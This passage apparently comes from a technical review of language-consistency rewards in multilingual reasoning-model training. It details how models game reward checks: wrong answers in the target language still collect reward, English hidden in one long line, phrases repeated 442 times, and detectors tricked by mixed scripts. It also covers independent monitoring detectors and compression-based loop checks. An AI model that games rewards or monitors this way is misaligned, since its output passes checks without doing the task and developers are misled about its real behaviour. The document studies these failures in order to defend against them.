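The large share of English examples may have made the reproduced model more likely to mix languages, and the short limit may have rewarded terse notes over full sentences. The longer limits in the original runs are also a problem, because langdetect's default settings would skip much of a long trace. The original 4B model, the closest in size to one of the reproduced models, averaged 99.7% consistency in the training languages, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it in the human check.

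### Language reward for wrong answers

A model can also earn language reward with text that really is in the target language but does not solve the problem. The Qwen3-4B run in which Li and colleagues rewarded the target language had two phases. With $C$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ a target-language score from 0 to 1, the rewards were

$$R_{\text{add}} = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gate}} = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$$

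Under the additive reward, a wrong answer with a trace entirely in Arabic receives 0.3. Wrong answers received 44% to 82% of the total reward across the recorded steps, with a reported peak of 92% early in the phase, and their language score rose to nearly 100%. Li and colleagues therefore switched to the gated reward, which gives nothing for a wrong answer.

These shares look alarming, but hard problems alone could produce them. If every response is in the target language and a share $a$ of them is correct, wrong answers receive

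$$\frac{0.3\,(1-a)}{0.3\,(1-a) + a}$$

of the reward. This is 82% at an accuracy of 6% and 44% at an accuracy of 28%. A large share therefore does not show that the model gave up correctness for language.

The total reward given to wrong answers is also a poor guide to what the model learns, because PPO uses differences from the expected reward, and this run normalised those differences across the batch. Once every response is in the target language, correct answers score 0.7 more than wrong ones under the additive reward and 1.0 more under the gated one, but normalisation removes most of that difference in scale. Gating matters more while the language still varies, because only the additive reward favours Arabic among wrong answers.

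Late in the additive phase, 20.5% of training rollouts were both correct and in the target language, compared with 43.8% late in the gated phase. Accuracy on the competition problems used for monitoring was 5.0% in the additive phase and 17.2% in the gated phase. Gating may not have caused the improvement, because the gated phase continued from the additive checkpoint at step 200, and Li and colleagues evaluated it at step 1,000. The gated phase also had half the response limit and twice the batch size.

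The final tests do not show a benefit from gating. On average across the five non-English languages, the additive checkpoint produced at least one correct, finished solution in the target language within 16 attempts on 83.4% of problems, compared with 81.7% for the gated checkpoint. After Li and colleagues removed the 14 problems that also appeared in the reinforcement data, the figures were 80.4% and 78.2%. They did not test a longer additive phase, which might have done more harm.

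*R3S* describes a compromise that gives answers passing the format, language and repetition checks a reward of 1 if they are correct and 0.1 if they are wrong. At an accuracy of 6%, compliant wrong answers would still receive about 61% of the total reward. Rewarding only correct answers does not help against mislabelled text either. M-Thinker already does this, and the mixed Thai trace reached a correct answer.

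### Other ways to collect the reward

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added reward term gives the model something new to exploit. A language check may be added to stop an earlier exploit of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* calls its script check against mixed text a hard constraint, but the reward only adds the language score (weight 1.0) to a score for similarity in meaning (weight 1.5). A mixed response therefore earns a higher total reward than one in the right language if its similarity score is more than 0.67 higher.

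*MO-GRPO* (2025) reports another experiment, in which a Llama model that should have written Chinese learned to write other languages because this raised one of its two rewards. Measured by a language detector outside the reward, the share of non-Chinese responses rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% under GRPO. After the researchers patched the reward to prevent this, the share was 1.2%. If the patch used the same detector, the 1.2% figure is weaker evidence, because the detector was no longer independent of the reward.

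The inserted text can also be much shorter. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models that put non-English tokens into English stories when their reward came from verifying the text themselves. A detector that assigns one label to the whole story would probably still label it English.

A model can also satisfy a language detector by repeating a phrase. After supervised fine-tuning, one of the models that Li and colleagues trained repeated an Arabic sentence 442 times and never answered the question, but the trace counted as Arabic. This happened before any language reward was used, so the reward did not cause the repetition. An additive language reward without other checks would still have rewarded the trace.

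A model might also pass the check by writing a very short trace. A trace that consists of one Thai sentence is 100% Thai, even if the model then does its calculations in English in an answer section that the check ignores. The length rule that Park and colleagues attached to their language bonus prevents only the most extreme cases.

### Scoring lines and counting scripts

Scoring each line makes it harder for a Thai introduction to hide a long English passage. But a model can still pass the check by putting the English into one long line. If 19 lines contain five Thai words each and the twentieth contains 400 English words, 95% of the lines are in Thai but only 19% of the words are. Calculating the share by characters as well as by lines would expose this. When Wang and colleagues checked their own model's longest lines for this, they found little mixing.

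Langdetect's rule about Latin letters also applies when it scores each line separately, so every line of a Korean trace could contain a few English words and still look entirely Korean. Counting the characters in each script before any letters are deleted would catch this, along with the Chinese and English in the Thai trace. It would still miss English in a French trace, and the program would have to remove formulas before counting.

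Li and colleagues filtered their supervised training data with tests that depended on the script. In Spanish and French traces, which use Latin script, English function words such as "the" and "of" had to make up less than 15% of the trace. In Chinese, Arabic and Russian traces, more than half of the characters had to be in the right script. These limits are sensible for removing failed translations, but a model could easily game them if they were used as a reward. Almost half of a Russian trace could be English, and a Spanish or French trace could include terse English notes such as "reduced form", which contain no function words.

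### A detector kept out of the reward

The most direct way to notice gaming is to run a second detector whose labels never affect training. If the model is improving, both detectors should find more text in the target language. If the pass rate on the detector used for the reward rises from 96% to 99.8% while the second detector's falls from 96% to 88%, the model has probably learned to produce text that the first detector mislabels.

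A second detector used to check the first should work differently from it. langid.py would be a poor check on langdetect, since both use naive Bayes on short character sequences. A language model can help where counting characters by script cannot separate the languages. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 on their own model's long lines, and it was independent of their reward, which used only langdetect. It would be less independent as a check on M-Thinker, whose reward already includes DeepSeek-V3 scores.

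Li and colleagues compared labels from langid.py with labels from a language model that was not given the langid.py output. On 609 non-English traces, the two estimates of the target-language share had a correlation of 0.979 and differed by 5.7 percentage points on average. This supports their overall results, although a few percentage points of English could still go undetected. Their threshold is also lenient, since a trace counts as being in the target language if at least half of its sampled segments are.

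A second detector can lose its independence even if it is never part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues tested every fifth checkpoint between steps 320 and 435, 24 in total, to find the best one. If a developer uses the second detector to make that choice, its errors influence which checkpoint is chosen, though their effect is far smaller than it would be in a reward. The developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint first and using the second detector only afterwards. If the second detector's labels later become part of the reward, the developer needs another detector for monitoring.

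### Repetition and fluency checks

A repetition check catches loops that a language detector accepts. Wang and colleagues give no reward to a response if, for example, a line of more than 50 characters occurs at least ten times. A model could still repeat the line nine times or change a word each time. Li and colleagues instead compress the text with a standard program and count a trace as looping if it shrinks by more than 85%. The Arabic loop shrank by 99%, while the finished solutions they print for the same problem shrank by 58% to 76%.

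The compression check works in any language, but it does not detect language mixing. A trace that moves between Thai, Chinese and English may even look less repetitive. The check also makes mistakes about loops. A language model reclassified 170 unfinished traces as either loops or responses that had run out of space. Its labels matched the automatic ones in 89.4% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.52.

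Fluency scores might catch broken words and sentences that change language halfway. A developer could calculate the text's probability under a separate language model, or have a judge model rate its fluency. Probability is a poor guide on its own, because repetitive text is easy to predict and correct mathematical notation may not be. The probability also depends on how well the separate model handles the target language.

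Judges may overlook language mixing if they are asked about something else. Li and colleagues compared translation models and chose one that left English phrases in its Chinese output, where only 87.7% of the text was in Chinese script. A judge still gave the Chinese translations 4.90 out of 5 for faithfulness. That score may have been fair, since faithfulness concerns meaning, but it would not have been a useful language check. Asking separately about meaning, fluency and foreign words would make the result easier to interpret.

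### Reading responses that passed

Speakers of the target language can judge whether a trace is understandable, which none of the automatic checks measure directly. They need to read responses that the detector passed, because those include the ones that successfully gamed it. Flagged responses are useful for finding false alarms in ordinary monitoring, but under a language reward, a developer who reads only flagged responses would never see a trace like the Thai one.

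Twenty responses per language are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If readers find no mixing in 20 responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. With 100 clean responses, the upper limit falls to about 3%.
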